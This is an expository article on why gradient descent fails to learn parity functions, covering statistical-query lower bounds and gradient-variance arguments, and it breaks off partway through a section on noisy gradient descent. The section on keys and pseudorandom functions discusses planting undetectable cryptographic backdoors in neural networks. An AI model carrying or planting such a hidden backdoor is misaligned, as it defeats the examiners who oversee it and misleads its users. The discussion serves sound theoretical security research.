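# Hardness of Learning Parities and Cryptographic Functions by Gradient Descent

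## Parity functions, gradient descent and the question about secret keys

A parity function takes a string of bits and returns the XOR of a fixed subset of them, which is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. A programmer can write one in a single line of code, but neural networks usually fail to learn one from examples. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, trace this difficulty back to Minsky and Papert's work on the perceptron, an early neural network. Parity has since become a standard test case for what can be learned by gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all modern neural networks.

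If the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, some functions that depend on a secret key are harder to learn than parity, because no efficient method of any kind can learn them from examples. Both kinds of difficulty bear on the AI security question of whether an ordinarily trained network could contain a part that only the holder of a key can find or use.

### Recovering a parity from examples

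Take an input of $n$ bits $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and call the chosen subset $S$. In bits, the parity is a sum modulo 2,

$$f(x) = c_1x_1 + c_2x_2 + \dots + c_nx_n \pmod 2,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if bit $i$ belongs to $S$ and 0 if it does not. Learning the parity means finding $c$. Many papers prefer signs. They replace the bit 0 with +1 and the bit 1 with −1, which turns XOR into multiplication, so that the parity becomes the product $p_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$. With $S = \{1,3,4\}$ and the input 1100, the bit version gives 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 and the sign version gives (−1)(+1)(+1) = −1, which is the same answer. The number of bits in $S$ is the degree of the parity. A sparse parity has a low degree, and the full parity uses every bit.

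Now suppose a learner does not know $S$ and sees four labelled examples.

| Input | Label | What it implies about $c$ (mod 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | $c_1 + c_2 = 1$ |
| 0110 | 1 | $c_2 + c_3 = 1$ |
| 0011 | 0 | $c_3 + c_4 = 0$ |
| 1011 | 1 | $c_1 + c_3 + c_4 = 1$ |

Adding the third equation to the fourth cancels $c_3$ and $c_4$, since each appears twice and 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2, and leaves $c_1 = 1$. The first equation then gives $c_2 = 0$, the second $c_3 = 1$ and the third $c_4 = 1$, so $S = \{1,3,4\}$. This is Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations. Zhao (2026) gives the general argument for $n$ bits in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

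Four examples were enough here because none of the four inputs was a sum of the others. Random inputs don't always have this property. With exactly $n$ random examples, the chance that the inputs are linearly independent is $(1-\tfrac12)(1-\tfrac14)\cdots(1-2^{-n})$, which is about 0.29 for large $n$ (Cut the Knot's *Probability of Degenerate Random Matrix in Z(2)* gives a short derivation). A few extra examples fix the problem. Any given wrong subset matches the true label on a random input half the time, so it matches on all $n + 10$ examples with probability $2^{-(n+10)}$. There are fewer than $2^n$ wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them matches on every example is below $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. For 100 bits, then, 110 examples are nearly always enough.

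The computation is cheap too. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) puts it at a number of examples proportional to $n$ and on the order of $n^3$ steps. The same paper contrasts this with a model that processes each example separately: elimination is fast because it can add one example to another. It is also brittle. If the third label above had been 1 instead of 0, the same steps would have produced $S = \{2,4\}$, with no sign that anything was wrong. (Recovering a parity when a fraction of the labels are wrong, known as learning parity with noise, is a far harder problem, and cryptographers build on it.)

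### Networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights. It consists of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, $[z]_+ = \max\{z, 0\}$, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, $m$ being its width, has the form

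$$N(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} u_j\,[\,w_j \cdot x + b_j\,]_+ .$$

Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer into the next.

Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the examples. A typical loss is the squared difference between the network's output and the correct label, averaged over the examples. The gradient of the loss lists how quickly the loss would change if each weight moved a little. Gradient descent starts from initial weights (the initialization, normally random), computes the gradient, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

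Gradient descent has two main versions. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) averages the gradient over all the data at every step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one example or a small batch at a time, which takes less computation per step but makes the gradient noisier. In GD, each example contributes only a term to an average, so no step resembles adding one equation to another, as Gaussian elimination does. SGD on single examples does not average within a step, and this difference matters a good deal in theory. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what either version can learn depends on how the number of examples per step compares with the numerical precision of the gradients.

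### What counts as learning

Learning is usually defined as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. The target function belongs to a known class, such as the parities on $n$ bits. A method PAC-learns the class if, for every target in it, every distribution of inputs and every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the method can use enough random labelled examples to return, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a rule that errs on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs. The method is efficient if its running time grows polynomially in $n$, like $n^3$, rather than exponentially, like $2^n$. Gaussian elimination PAC-learns parities efficiently. For some distributions, the equations may leave several candidates for $c$, but with enough examples any of them predicts well.

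Weak learning requires only that the rule predict noticeably better than chance. The threshold varies between papers. Abbe and Sandon require accuracy to exceed one half by a margin that does not shrink as $n$ grows. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026), which concerns a function from number theory, allows the margin to shrink, but no faster than one over a polynomial. Impossibility proofs often rule out weak learning because doing so also rules out anything more ambitious.

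Lowering the required accuracy does not help the learner much with parities. Suppose the target is $\{1,3,4\}$ and the learner has found $\{1,3\}$, two of the three bits. The two parities agree exactly when bit 4 is 0, which is on 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a nearly correct subset predicts no better than random guessing.

### Expressing a function and learning it

A neural network can fail to learn a function for three reasons. There may be no setting of the weights that computes the function (approximation error), the examples may not determine it (estimation error), or training may not find the right weights even though they exist and the examples identify them (optimization error). Abbe and Sandon, as well as Pozdnyakov, attribute the main difficulty with neural networks to optimization error.

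Parity is about as clean a case as one could want. A small network can compute it exactly. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, give a one-hidden-layer ReLU network of width $|S|+1$, where $|S|$ is the degree. For $S = \{1,3,4\}$, with inputs written as signs, it has four hidden units

$$h_j = [\,4 - 2j - (x_1 + x_3 + x_4)\,]_+, \qquad j = 0, 1, 2, 3,$$

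and its output is $h_0 - 4h_1 + 8h_2 - 12h_3$. The sum $x_1 + x_3 + x_4$ is all it needs, since the sum fixes how many of the three inputs are −1, and the parity depends only on whether that count is odd.

| Inputs in $S$ equal to −1 | $h_0$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |

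Each unit after $h_0$ switches on once the count reaches its threshold, and reverses the slope of the output. The same pattern works for any $S$, with biases $|S| + 1 - 2j$ and output weights $4j(-1)^j$ after the first, so the weights never need to be large. More generally, any Boolean function that a computer can evaluate in time $T$ has a network of size on the order of $T^2$, as Pozdnyakov notes, so a lack of expressive power is rarely what prevents learning.

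The examples also determine a parity, as the elimination argument showed, but in ordinary practice training does not find it. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, gave several learners 200 labelled strings of 100 bits. Language models with one to two billion weights, some trained from scratch and some fine-tuned, scored between 48.6% and 54.3% on new inputs across four kinds of parity, where guessing gives 50%. More data did not help. A smaller model trained on 100,000 examples of a parity of 10 hidden bits fitted all of them but still scored 50.7% on new ones.

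What makes the experiment useful is the comparison. Singhal and colleagues also showed the examples to GPT-5-Thinking, asked it for up to five candidate programs, and kept the one that did best on held-out data. With 200 examples in total this reached 100% on all four parities. The information was there, in other words, and a different procedure could extract it. (The model needed to run code to do this. Without tools, the same setup scored 50.4% on the 10-bit parity.)

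Gradient descent can fail to learn parities for reasons other than getting stuck in a bad local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though better settings exist elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen et al., 2026) studies tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of model that combines its inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. These models can express every parity, but here too gradient descent provably cannot learn the class efficiently. Yet every local minimum is a global one, provided its weights are as small as they can be for the function they compute. The paper attributes the difficulty to saddle points, where the gradient vanishes although lower loss lies nearby. For parity, it proves that the loss around one such half-learned point becomes exponentially flat as $n$ grows. Real networks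 may not fail in the same way, but the result shows that the absence of bad local minima does not guarantee efficient learning.

Any claim that a function is hard to learn needs careful wording. As Shoshani and Shamir point out, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns one fixed parity trivially learns that parity. Someone who knows $S$ could also build it into a network's starting weights. The claim is therefore sensible if either $S$ is unknown and the designer may choose any starting weights, or $S$ is fixed and the starting weights are the ordinary random ones. In both cases, the hardness belongs to the training method as much as to the function, since Gaussian elimination solves the same problem in a fraction of a second.

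### Keys, pseudorandom functions and backdoors

A secret key is a string, normally random, that selects one function from a large public family. The vector $c$ is loosely a key too, but a poor one, because anybody with slightly more than $n$ examples can work it out. Cryptographers want keyed functions that resist this. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with the key, but without it no efficient observer can distinguish the function's outputs from coin flips, even after seeing many of them. No efficient method can therefore learn a pseudorandom function, even weakly. If one could, an observer could train it on some outputs and test its predictions on new inputs. The predictions would be right noticeably more than half the time for the pseudorandom function but only about half the time for real coin flips, so the observer could distinguish the two.

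As with a parity, a network of moderate size can compute a pseudorandom function, key included, and examples determine the function in principle. With a 128-bit key, a few hundred examples rule out every key whose function errs on more than a quarter of inputs. The difference is that an efficient algorithm can learn parities, even though gradient descent fails to, while no efficient algorithm can learn a pseudorandom function. This assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which nobody has proved, but the assumption is mild by the standards of the field. Abbe and colleagues equate it with the existence of cryptography.

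Secret keys enter the study of neural networks through backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model, and it is undetectable if no efficient examiner without the secret key can find it. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that, for a large class of networks, whoever trains the model can plant a backdoor and keep the result statistically close to an honestly trained model, even for an examiner who sees every weight. The backdoor lets its owner find, for any input, a very different input that the network maps to nearly the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently.

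Proofs of this kind rely on an attacker who gives the network key-dependent structure, meaning some part or property that depends on a secret key and that nobody without the key can feasibly exploit or work out. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), existing cryptographic backdoors introduce the key through the randomness of training, directly through the weights, or through the attacker's free choice of the function. An ordinary training run has no attacker, only data, random starting weights and many gradient steps. Could it produce key-dependent structure anyway? If the structure had to be learned from examples, the hardness of learning would be strong evidence against this. How strong depends on how closely real training resembles the methods in the theorems, and on whether such structure could arise without being learned from examples.

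## Why averages over data do not reveal a parity

Full-batch gradient descent depends on the data only through averages. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1993; full version 1998) proves that no algorithm restricted to such averages can feasibly learn parities if the averages come with a small error. The proof uses little more than Pythagoras's theorem.

### Statistical queries

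Kearns studied a learner that cannot look at individual examples. Instead it chooses a function $\varphi(x,y)$ of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and a tolerance $\tau$. It then receives some number $v$ with

$$\big|\,v - \mathbb{E}[\varphi(x, f(x))]\,\big| \le \tau,$$

where $f$ is the target function and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data distribution. This exchange is one statistical query (SQ). A learner could ask, for instance, how often the label agrees with bit 7, to within one percentage point. Any $v$ within the tolerance is a legitimate reply, so a method counts as learning in this model only if it succeeds whichever legitimate replies it gets.

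An efficient SQ learner makes at most polynomially many queries, and $1/\tau$ may also grow only polynomially in $n$. The limit on $\tau$ is there because a smaller tolerance requires more data. The survey *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) puts the number of random examples needed to answer a query on the order of $1/\tau^2$, times a logarithmic factor. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore requires tens of thousands of examples, and a tolerance of one in a million requires trillions.

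Kearns studied such learners because of noise in the labels. Suppose each label is wrong with probability $\eta$, independently of everything else. A single example is unreliable, but an average is easy to correct. If the query multiplies the label by some function $g(x)$, the wrong labels shrink its average by the factor $1-2\eta$. With 20% of labels wrong, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.3, and dividing by 0.6 restores it. If the query ignores the label, the noise has no effect. Kearns showed that every query is a mixture of these two cases. Any class that is efficiently learnable from statistical queries is therefore also efficiently learnable from noisy labels, at any noise rate below one half. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$.

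Kearns found that practically every class then known to be efficiently PAC-learnable could also be learned from statistical queries alone. Parities were the notable exception among the classes he considered. In one of his examples, the inputs are random points on a sphere in $n$ dimensions, and each label records which side of an unknown plane through the centre the point lies on. The learner tries $n$ candidate planes and asks how often each one gives the right label. A candidate's error rate is its angle to the true plane divided by $\pi$, so each reply gives one coordinate of the true plane's normal vector. Even a wrong candidate therefore helps to locate the true plane, which is not true of parities.

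### The lower bound for parities

Let the inputs be uniformly random strings of $n$ signs, and let the label be $y = p_S(x)$ for an unknown $S$. Take any query $\varphi$. Because $y$ is either +1 or −1, the query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies it:

$$\varphi(x,y) = a(x) + y\,b(x), \qquad a(x) = \frac{\varphi(x,1)+\varphi(x,-1)}{2}, \qquad b(x) = \frac{\varphi(x,1)-\varphi(x,-1)}{2}.$$

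(Reyzin credits this step to Bshouty and Feldman.) The true average is then

$$\mathbb{E}[a(x)] + \mathbb{E}[b(x)\,p_S(x)].$$

$\mathbb{E}[a]$ is the same for every $S$ and equals the average the query would have if the labels were coin flips. So a reply can carry information about $S$ only through $\mathbb{E}[b\,p_S]$, the correlation between $b$ and the parity. This correlation is the Fourier coefficient $\hat b(S)$ of $b$ at $S$.

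The Fourier coefficients of one function cannot all be large. Multiply two parities $p_S$ and $p_T$, and the bits that are in both sets cancel, since $x_i^2 = 1$. What remains is the parity of the bits that are in exactly one of the sets. If $S$ and $T$ differ, that parity is +1 on exactly half of all inputs, so the product averages to zero. The $2^n$ parities therefore behave like perpendicular arrows of length 1. There are as many of them as there are inputs, which is enough to build any function of the inputs as a weighted sum. Pythagoras's theorem, in this setting known as Parseval's identity, then gives

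$$\sum_S \hat b(S)^2 = \mathbb{E}[b(x)^2] \le 1.$$

So for each query, the squared coefficients of $b$ sum to at most 1 over all the parities. If $b$ is a parity, its coefficient is 1 at that parity and zero at all the others. If $b$ is the majority vote of the first three bits, it equals $(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)/2$, so its coefficient is $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$ at four parities and zero at all the others, however many bits the input has.

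If $N$ parities have coefficients larger than $\tau$ in absolute value, their squares sum to more than $N\tau^2$, so $N$ is less than $1/\tau^2$. For every other parity, $\mathbb{E}[a]$ is within $\tau$ of the true average, so it is a valid reply. Suppose the learner always gets this reply. Since the reply does not depend on $S$, neither does the learner's next query, and adapting queries to earlier replies does not help. After $q$ queries, the learner has ruled out fewer than $q/\tau^2$ parities, and all the rest fit the replies equally well.

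There are $2^{100}$ parities on 100 bits, about $1.27\times10^{30}$. With a tolerance $\tau$ of one in a million, each query rules out at most $10^{12}$ of them, so ruling out all but one takes about $10^{18}$ queries. This would take about 40 years at a billion queries a second, and at 200 bits the number of queries rises to about $10^{48}$. Answering each query from data would take on the order of $10^{12}$ examples, while Gaussian elimination solves the 100-bit problem with 110 examples in total. In general, the number of queries for $n$ bits is about $2^n\tau^2$, as Zhao also derives. This is very large unless $\tau$ is close to $2^{-n/2}$, which is about $10^{-15}$ for 100 bits.

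The same argument rules out weak learning. Suppose the learner finally outputs a rule $h$ and hopes for a correlation of at least $\gamma$ with the target, which means an accuracy of $(1+\gamma)/2$. Parseval's identity applies to $h$ as well, so $h$ can do this for at most $1/\gamma^2$ parities. If $S$ is a uniformly random subset, the learner's chance of success is therefore at most

$$\frac{q/\tau^2 + 1/\gamma^2}{2^n}.$$

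Lowering the target to 51% accuracy ($\gamma = 0.02$) adds only 2,500 parities to the count, which is nothing next to $10^{30}$.

Kearns's own proof was slightly different in that he computed how much the correct answer to a query varies when $S$ is random. He found a variance of at most $2^{-(n+2)}$ and concluded that one reply would fit nearly all parities. Both proofs bound the information the learner receives, so they hold even if the learner has unlimited computing power between queries. They also rely on no unproven assumption, unlike the hardness of pseudorandom functions.

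Averages would reveal the parity if the replies had no error. Blum, Furst and colleagues point out in *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (1994) that with a tolerance of zero, the learner could ask whether a particular labelled example has nonzero probability, and so find the label of any input it chose. For a parity, $n$ such questions are enough, because the input in which only bit $i$ is −1 has label −1 exactly when $i$ belongs to $S$. With 100 bits, though, the learner would have to distinguish an average of $2^{-100}$ from zero.

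Gaussian elimination is not subject to the bound because it uses individual examples instead of averages, which is also why a single wrong label can ruin its result. Some methods that do not rely on statistical queries can still cope with wrong labels. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, 2000) shows that a class of parities on a small, known block of bits can be learned efficiently from examples with noisy labels but not from statistical queries.

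### SQ dimension and other classes

The proof used only one fact about parities, which is that there are very many of them and no two are correlated. Blum and colleagues turned this into a general measure. The SQ dimension of a class, for a given distribution of inputs, is the largest $d$ such that the class contains $d$ functions $f_1,\dots,f_d$ with

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f_i(x) f_j(x)]\,\big| \le \frac{1}{d^3} \qquad \text{for all } i \ne j.$$

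(Later papers often allow $1/d$ instead.) For parities on uniform inputs it is $2^n$.

They proved that if $d$ is at least 16 and every tolerance is at least $d^{-1/3}$, a learner needs at least $d^{1/3}/2$ queries to do even slightly better than chance. Conversely, they proved that $d$ queries with a tolerance of $1/(3d^3)$ are enough for weak learning. The learner has a largest possible set of nearly uncorrelated functions from the class built into it, and it queries the target's correlation with each member. At least one of these correlations must be noticeable, because otherwise the target could be added to the set to make it larger. The SQ dimension therefore determines, up to polynomial factors, how many queries weak learning takes.

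When the functions are only nearly uncorrelated, Parseval's identity no longer applies directly. Reyzin presents a short substitute by Szörényi. Let $A$ be the set of functions whose correlation with the query function $h$ is at least $\tau$. Their sum then has a correlation of at least $|A|\tau$ with $h$. But the sum of nearly perpendicular functions is not very long: its squared length is at most $|A| + |A|^2/d$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $(|A|\tau)^2$ cannot exceed this, so

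$$|A| \le \frac{d}{d\tau^2 - 1},$$

which is close to $1/\tau^2$ when $d$ is large. Allowing for negative correlations too, the learner needs at least $(d\tau^2-1)/2$ queries. In the 100-bit example this is about $6\times10^{17}$, half of the direct count. The proof is still in use: *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025) adapts it to the problem of estimating how far a function is from a given class.

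Many familiar classes have a large SQ dimension because they contain parities. A decision tree that tests 10 bits has 1,024 leaves and can compute any parity of those bits. If the input has 1,024 bits, there are about $3.3\times10^{23}$ ways to choose the 10. Trees and logical formulas of size $n$ can compute every parity of about $\log n$ bits, and the number of such parities grows faster than any polynomial. Blum and colleagues concluded that neither class is even weakly learnable from statistical queries on uniform inputs. The result also applies to ID3, a practical algorithm for growing decision trees, and to any variant that still works by estimating averages. Finite automata are even harder to learn this way, since $2n+1$ states are enough to compute any parity of $n$ bits.

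By the same measure, the obstacle disappears when the parity's degree is low and the learner knows it. There are only 161,700 parities of degree 3 on 100 bits, so the learner can query each one's correlation with the target, and even a coarse tolerance such as 0.4 is enough to distinguish a correlation of 1 from 0.

SQ dimension is very different from VC dimension, the standard measure of how many examples a class requires when computation is unlimited. Parities on $n$ bits have VC dimension $n$, consistent with elimination needing only slightly more than $n$ examples, but their SQ dimension is $2^n$. Reyzin cites a theorem of Sherstov that the gap between the two measures is never more than exponential, so the gap for parities is about as large as possible.

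A small SQ dimension guarantees only weak learning, which on a fixed distribution can be far from accurate. Reyzin's example is functions of the form "bit 1 is true, or a certain parity is true". Such a function is true on three quarters of all inputs, so a rule that always answers "true" is 75% accurate without any learning. Getting close to 100% still takes exponentially many queries, because the learner has to find the parity. A model can therefore score well on average without learning any of the hard part of its target.

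### Gradients as statistical queries

Gradient descent fits this framework with almost no translation. Let $N_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, and let the loss on one example be $\tfrac12(N_w(x)-y)^2$. The population gradient is the gradient of the loss averaged over the whole data distribution. Its entry for weight $w_i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\big(N_w(x) - y\big)\frac{\partial N_w(x)}{\partial w_i}\right] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[N_w(x)\frac{\partial N_w(x)}{\partial w_i}\right] - \mathbb{E}\!\left[y\,\frac{\partial N_w(x)}{\partial w_i}\right].$$

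This is the average of a function of $x$ and $y$, so it is the answer to a statistical query once the function is scaled or clipped to lie between −1 and 1. As in the proof, it splits into two parts. The average to the left of the minus sign does not involve the label, and the one to the right is the Fourier coefficient of $\partial N_w/\partial w_i$ at $S$. The choice of $S$ therefore affects a weight's update only through the correlation between the parity and that weight's derivative, and this correlation is at most $\tau$ for all but $1/\tau^2$ parities.

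A run of $T$ steps on a network with $p$ weights amounts to $Tp$ queries, so a million steps with a million weights amount to $10^{12}$ queries. At a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, these queries rule out at most $10^{24}$ of the $1.27\times10^{30}$ parities on 100 bits, which is less than one in a million. So for a random $S$, there is a more than 99.9999% chance that errors within the tolerance could make the entire run identical to a run on coin-flip labels.

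In real training, limited numerical precision acts as the tolerance. Abbe and colleagues make this exact with a model in which the computer clips every gradient entry to lie between −1 and 1 and rounds it to a multiple of $\rho$, the gradient precision. They prove that if the number of examples per step, $b$, is large enough that $b\rho^2$ exceeds a constant times $\log(Tp/\delta)$, then $Tp$ statistical queries with a tolerance of $\rho/8$ can simulate the run with at most $\delta$ more error. A similar result holds for full-batch GD when its precision is low relative to the size of the data set. The lower bound therefore applies to low-precision GD.

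The condition is demanding, though. A tolerance of one in a million corresponds to $\rho = 8\times10^{-6}$, and $b\rho^2$ is then above 1 only if each step uses more than 15 billion examples. At a precision of 0.01, ten thousand examples times the logarithmic factor would do. (When precision is fine relative to the number of examples, gradient descent can in principle go beyond statistical queries, but this takes specially built networks.)

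The argument does not depend on the architecture. Furman and colleagues note that the hardness applies to any class of models that can express all the parities, whatever else the class can express.

The framework also applies to data without labels. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (Kumar, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn to reproduce a distribution of bit strings. If the strings are random except that the number of 1s is always even, any $n-1$ of the $n$ bits are independent coin flips, so a query that leaves out at least one bit has the same average as it would for completely random strings. Kumar and colleagues model training as queries that each involve only a few bits. This is a stronger assumption than Kearns's, and they justify it partly by observing that networks tend to learn local features first. They also trained a convolutional network on the pattern of failed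 checks in the toric code, a quantum error-correcting code in which the number of failed checks is always even. As predicted, on a 7 by 7 grid with error rates above about 0.109, the network did not learn that the number is even.

### What the bound leaves open

In the proof, the learner always receives $\mathbb{E}[a]$, although the exact answer would include the small correction $\hat b(S)$. The proof therefore lets an adversary choose errors that hide $S$, whereas real errors come from sampling and rounding and are not chosen to hide anything. Shoshani and Shamir call this a weakness of the standard explanation, even though the adversary needs only exponentially small errors for parities.

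Lower bounds that allow adversarial error can overstate how many examples SGD needs. In *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, Barzilai and Shamir (2026) consider a target that copies one of $d$ input bits. A number of examples proportional to $\log d$ is enough to learn this target, and by a result of Amid and Warmuth, SGD on a simple two-layer network achieves it. The correct bit matches the label on every example, and with a million bits, 30 examples leave less than a 0.1% chance that any wrong bit does too. But when each query returns a whole vector, like a gradient, and the error is measured by vector length, Barzilai and Shamir prove that the learner needs at least $\tau^2d/2$ queries, which suggests that the number of examples must grow polynomially with $d$. If the query returns the average of $y\,x$, scaled so that each example contributes a vector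 of length 1, the true answer for a million bits has a length of only 0.001. An adversary with even a small tolerance can erase it, but ordinary sampling noise does not.

This objection seems weaker for parities than for single bits. In the honest statistical query model, every reply is the actual average over newly drawn examples. Reyzin reports Yang's theorem that a learner in this model still needs a total number of examples at least proportional to the SQ dimension, which is exponential for parities. But the model draws a fresh sample for every average, while a gradient step computes the averages for all the weights from the same batch. Abbe and colleagues show that this sharing, at fine enough precision, lets a learner exceed the limits of statistical queries. Without using the statistical query framework, Barzilai and Shamir analyse plain SGD with one example per step. They prove that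 two-layer networks trained this way cannot learn certain periodic functions, which are continuous-input relatives of parities, from polynomially many examples. This is good evidence that the failure does not depend on an adversary, at least for standard networks.

The bound also does not show that any particular parity is hard. It shows that any given algorithm fails on nearly all of the $2^n$ parities, but the exceptions could be any of them. For example, a learner can detect the full parity with a single query for the average of $y\,x_1x_2\cdots x_n$, because the reply is near 1 if the target is the full parity and near 0 if it is any other. Yet standard networks fail to learn the full parity in practice, as Shoshani and Shamir point out, even at moderate $n$. Counting parities cannot explain this failure, so an explanation has to examine the specific queries that gradient descent makes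 from an ordinary random start.

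## How little the gradient says about the target

In the lower bound for statistical queries, an adversary can choose each error to hide the parity. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, instead took the exact gradient and measured how much it changes when the target changes. They found that for parities the gradient hardly changes, whatever the network.

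### The variance of the gradient

Fix a network and a setting $w$ of its weights. Draw a target $h$ at random from a class $H$, and let $\nabla F_h(w)$ be the gradient of the loss averaged over all inputs. The measure is the variance of this vector over the choice of target:

$$\mathrm{Var}(H, w) = \mathbb{E}_h\big\|\nabla F_h(w) - \mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}(w)\big\|^2 .$$

If the variance is zero, every target gives the same gradient, so the gradient contains no information about which target produced the labels.

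Suppose that no two functions in $H$ are correlated and that each has a mean square of at most 1. Let $g(x)$ be the vector of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights, and let $G^2$ be an upper bound on the average of $\|g(x)\|^2$. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(H, w) \le \frac{G^2}{|H|}.$$

The proof is short for the squared loss. As the previous section showed, the target affects the gradient entry for weight $j$ only through the correlation between $h$ and $g_j$. By the earlier Pythagorean argument, the squares of these correlations sum to at most $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]$ over the class, so their average over a random target is at most $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]/|H|$. Summing these bounds over the weights gives the result.

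For example, if $g_j$ is the majority vote of three input bits, the average square is exactly $2^{-n}$, which is 1/8 for $n = 3$ and about $8\times10^{-31}$ for $n = 100$.

The same bound holds for the usual classification losses, which depend only on the product of the label and the output and have a slope of at most 1. Their slope splits into two parts, as a statistical query does.

The architecture affects the bound only through $G$. If every derivative has magnitude about 1, $G^2$ is about the number of weights, so a billion weights offset only 30 extra input bits.

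The gradient can be large even when its variance across parities is small. With the squared loss, the part of the gradient that does not involve the label pulls the network's outputs towards zero, and this pull can be strong. The weights may therefore move a long way during training, but in nearly the same direction for every parity.

### Early experiments

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks on random parities of $d$ bits. They used one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units, several times more than needed to express any such parity, with uniformly random inputs and the hinge loss. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $d$ grew. At around 30 bits, the network did no better than chance in any reasonable time.

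Even with only 30 input bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a typical size of at most $G/2^{15}$, about one part in 33,000 of $G$. Rounding alone would not erase it, because 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven digits. Sampling error is a larger problem. A gradient averaged over $b$ examples has a random error of roughly $G/\sqrt b$, which falls to the size of the signal only when $b$ reaches $2^{30}$, or about a billion, the number of possible inputs.

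In another of their experiments, each input was a tuple of $k$ small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the slopes. A network trained on this label alone succeeded with one or two images and failed completely with three, even after 20,000 steps. When training also used the slope of each image as a label, 2,500 steps were enough. Every image counted toward the parity, so the network did not have to find a hidden subset. It failed because it could not learn from the parity label alone to tell which way the line in each image sloped.

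For an idealized version of this task, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the gradient variance falls exponentially with $k$. The bound contains an unspecified constant, so it does not imply that the break comes at $k = 3$. Their measurements are more convincing evidence for that. They measured the ratio of the average label-dependent gradient at the start of training to its spread across examples, and it became extremely small from $k = 3$ on.

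Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, tried a longer input, a 13 by 13 grid in which each square was black with probability one half. The label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers and 128 ReLU units learned its 1,000 training images within 80 passes, but its accuracy on new images stayed at chance. Gaussian elimination would have needed about 180 images. (The target was the full parity, which results about random subsets do not cover directly.)

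### Why a small variance is not yet a proof

The variance bound applies to weights chosen independently of the target. After one training step, the weights depend very slightly on the target. Exact arithmetic preserves even a difference of $2^{-50}$, and the bound does not rule out later steps amplifying it.

The bound also applies only to the gradient averaged over all inputs. Gradients on single examples vary a great deal with the target, and Abbe and Sandon point out that a suitable algorithm could reconstruct the parity from a list of these gradients.

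One way to complete the argument is to assume that the learner receives each gradient with an error of up to $\delta$. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) restates a theorem of this kind by Shamir. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random target's gradient at a fixed $w$ lies further than $\delta$ from the average gradient is at most $\mathrm{Var}/\delta^2$. If it lies within $\delta$, the learner can be given the average gradient instead. As in the lower bound for statistical queries, a learner who always receives the average learns nothing about the target, so the variance bound applies again at the next step. Over $T$ steps, the chance that any of the gradients lies further than $\delta$ from the average is at most $T\,\mathrm{Var}/\delta^2$. For 100 bits, with $G = 1$ and $\delta$ equal to one in a million, this chance is less than one in a billion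 after a billion steps.

This brings the adversary back, though, because someone has to choose to send the average gradient.

Takhanov's own contribution is a variance bound for classes in which the target's values at two different inputs are nearly independent, with LWE as one application. The bound also depends on how often two randomly drawn inputs coincide, so it is tight when the inputs spread over very many strings and looser when they concentrate on fewer. Whether the variance is small therefore depends on both the targets and the input distribution, and changing the distribution could make the gradient informative.

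### Noisy gradient descent

Abbe and Sandon replace the adversary with random noise. In their version of noisy gradient descent, each step averages the gradient over $m$ fresh examples, multiplies it by a learning rate $\gamma$, and subtracts the result from the weights. It then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. The procedure also clips each gradient entry to $[-A, A]$.

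Two quantities determine what this procedure can learn. The first is the cross-predictability of the targets, which is the average squared correlation between two functions $F$ and $F'$ drawn independently from the class:

$$\mathrm{CP} = \mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\big(\mathbb{E}_x[F(x)F'(x)]\big)^2 .$$

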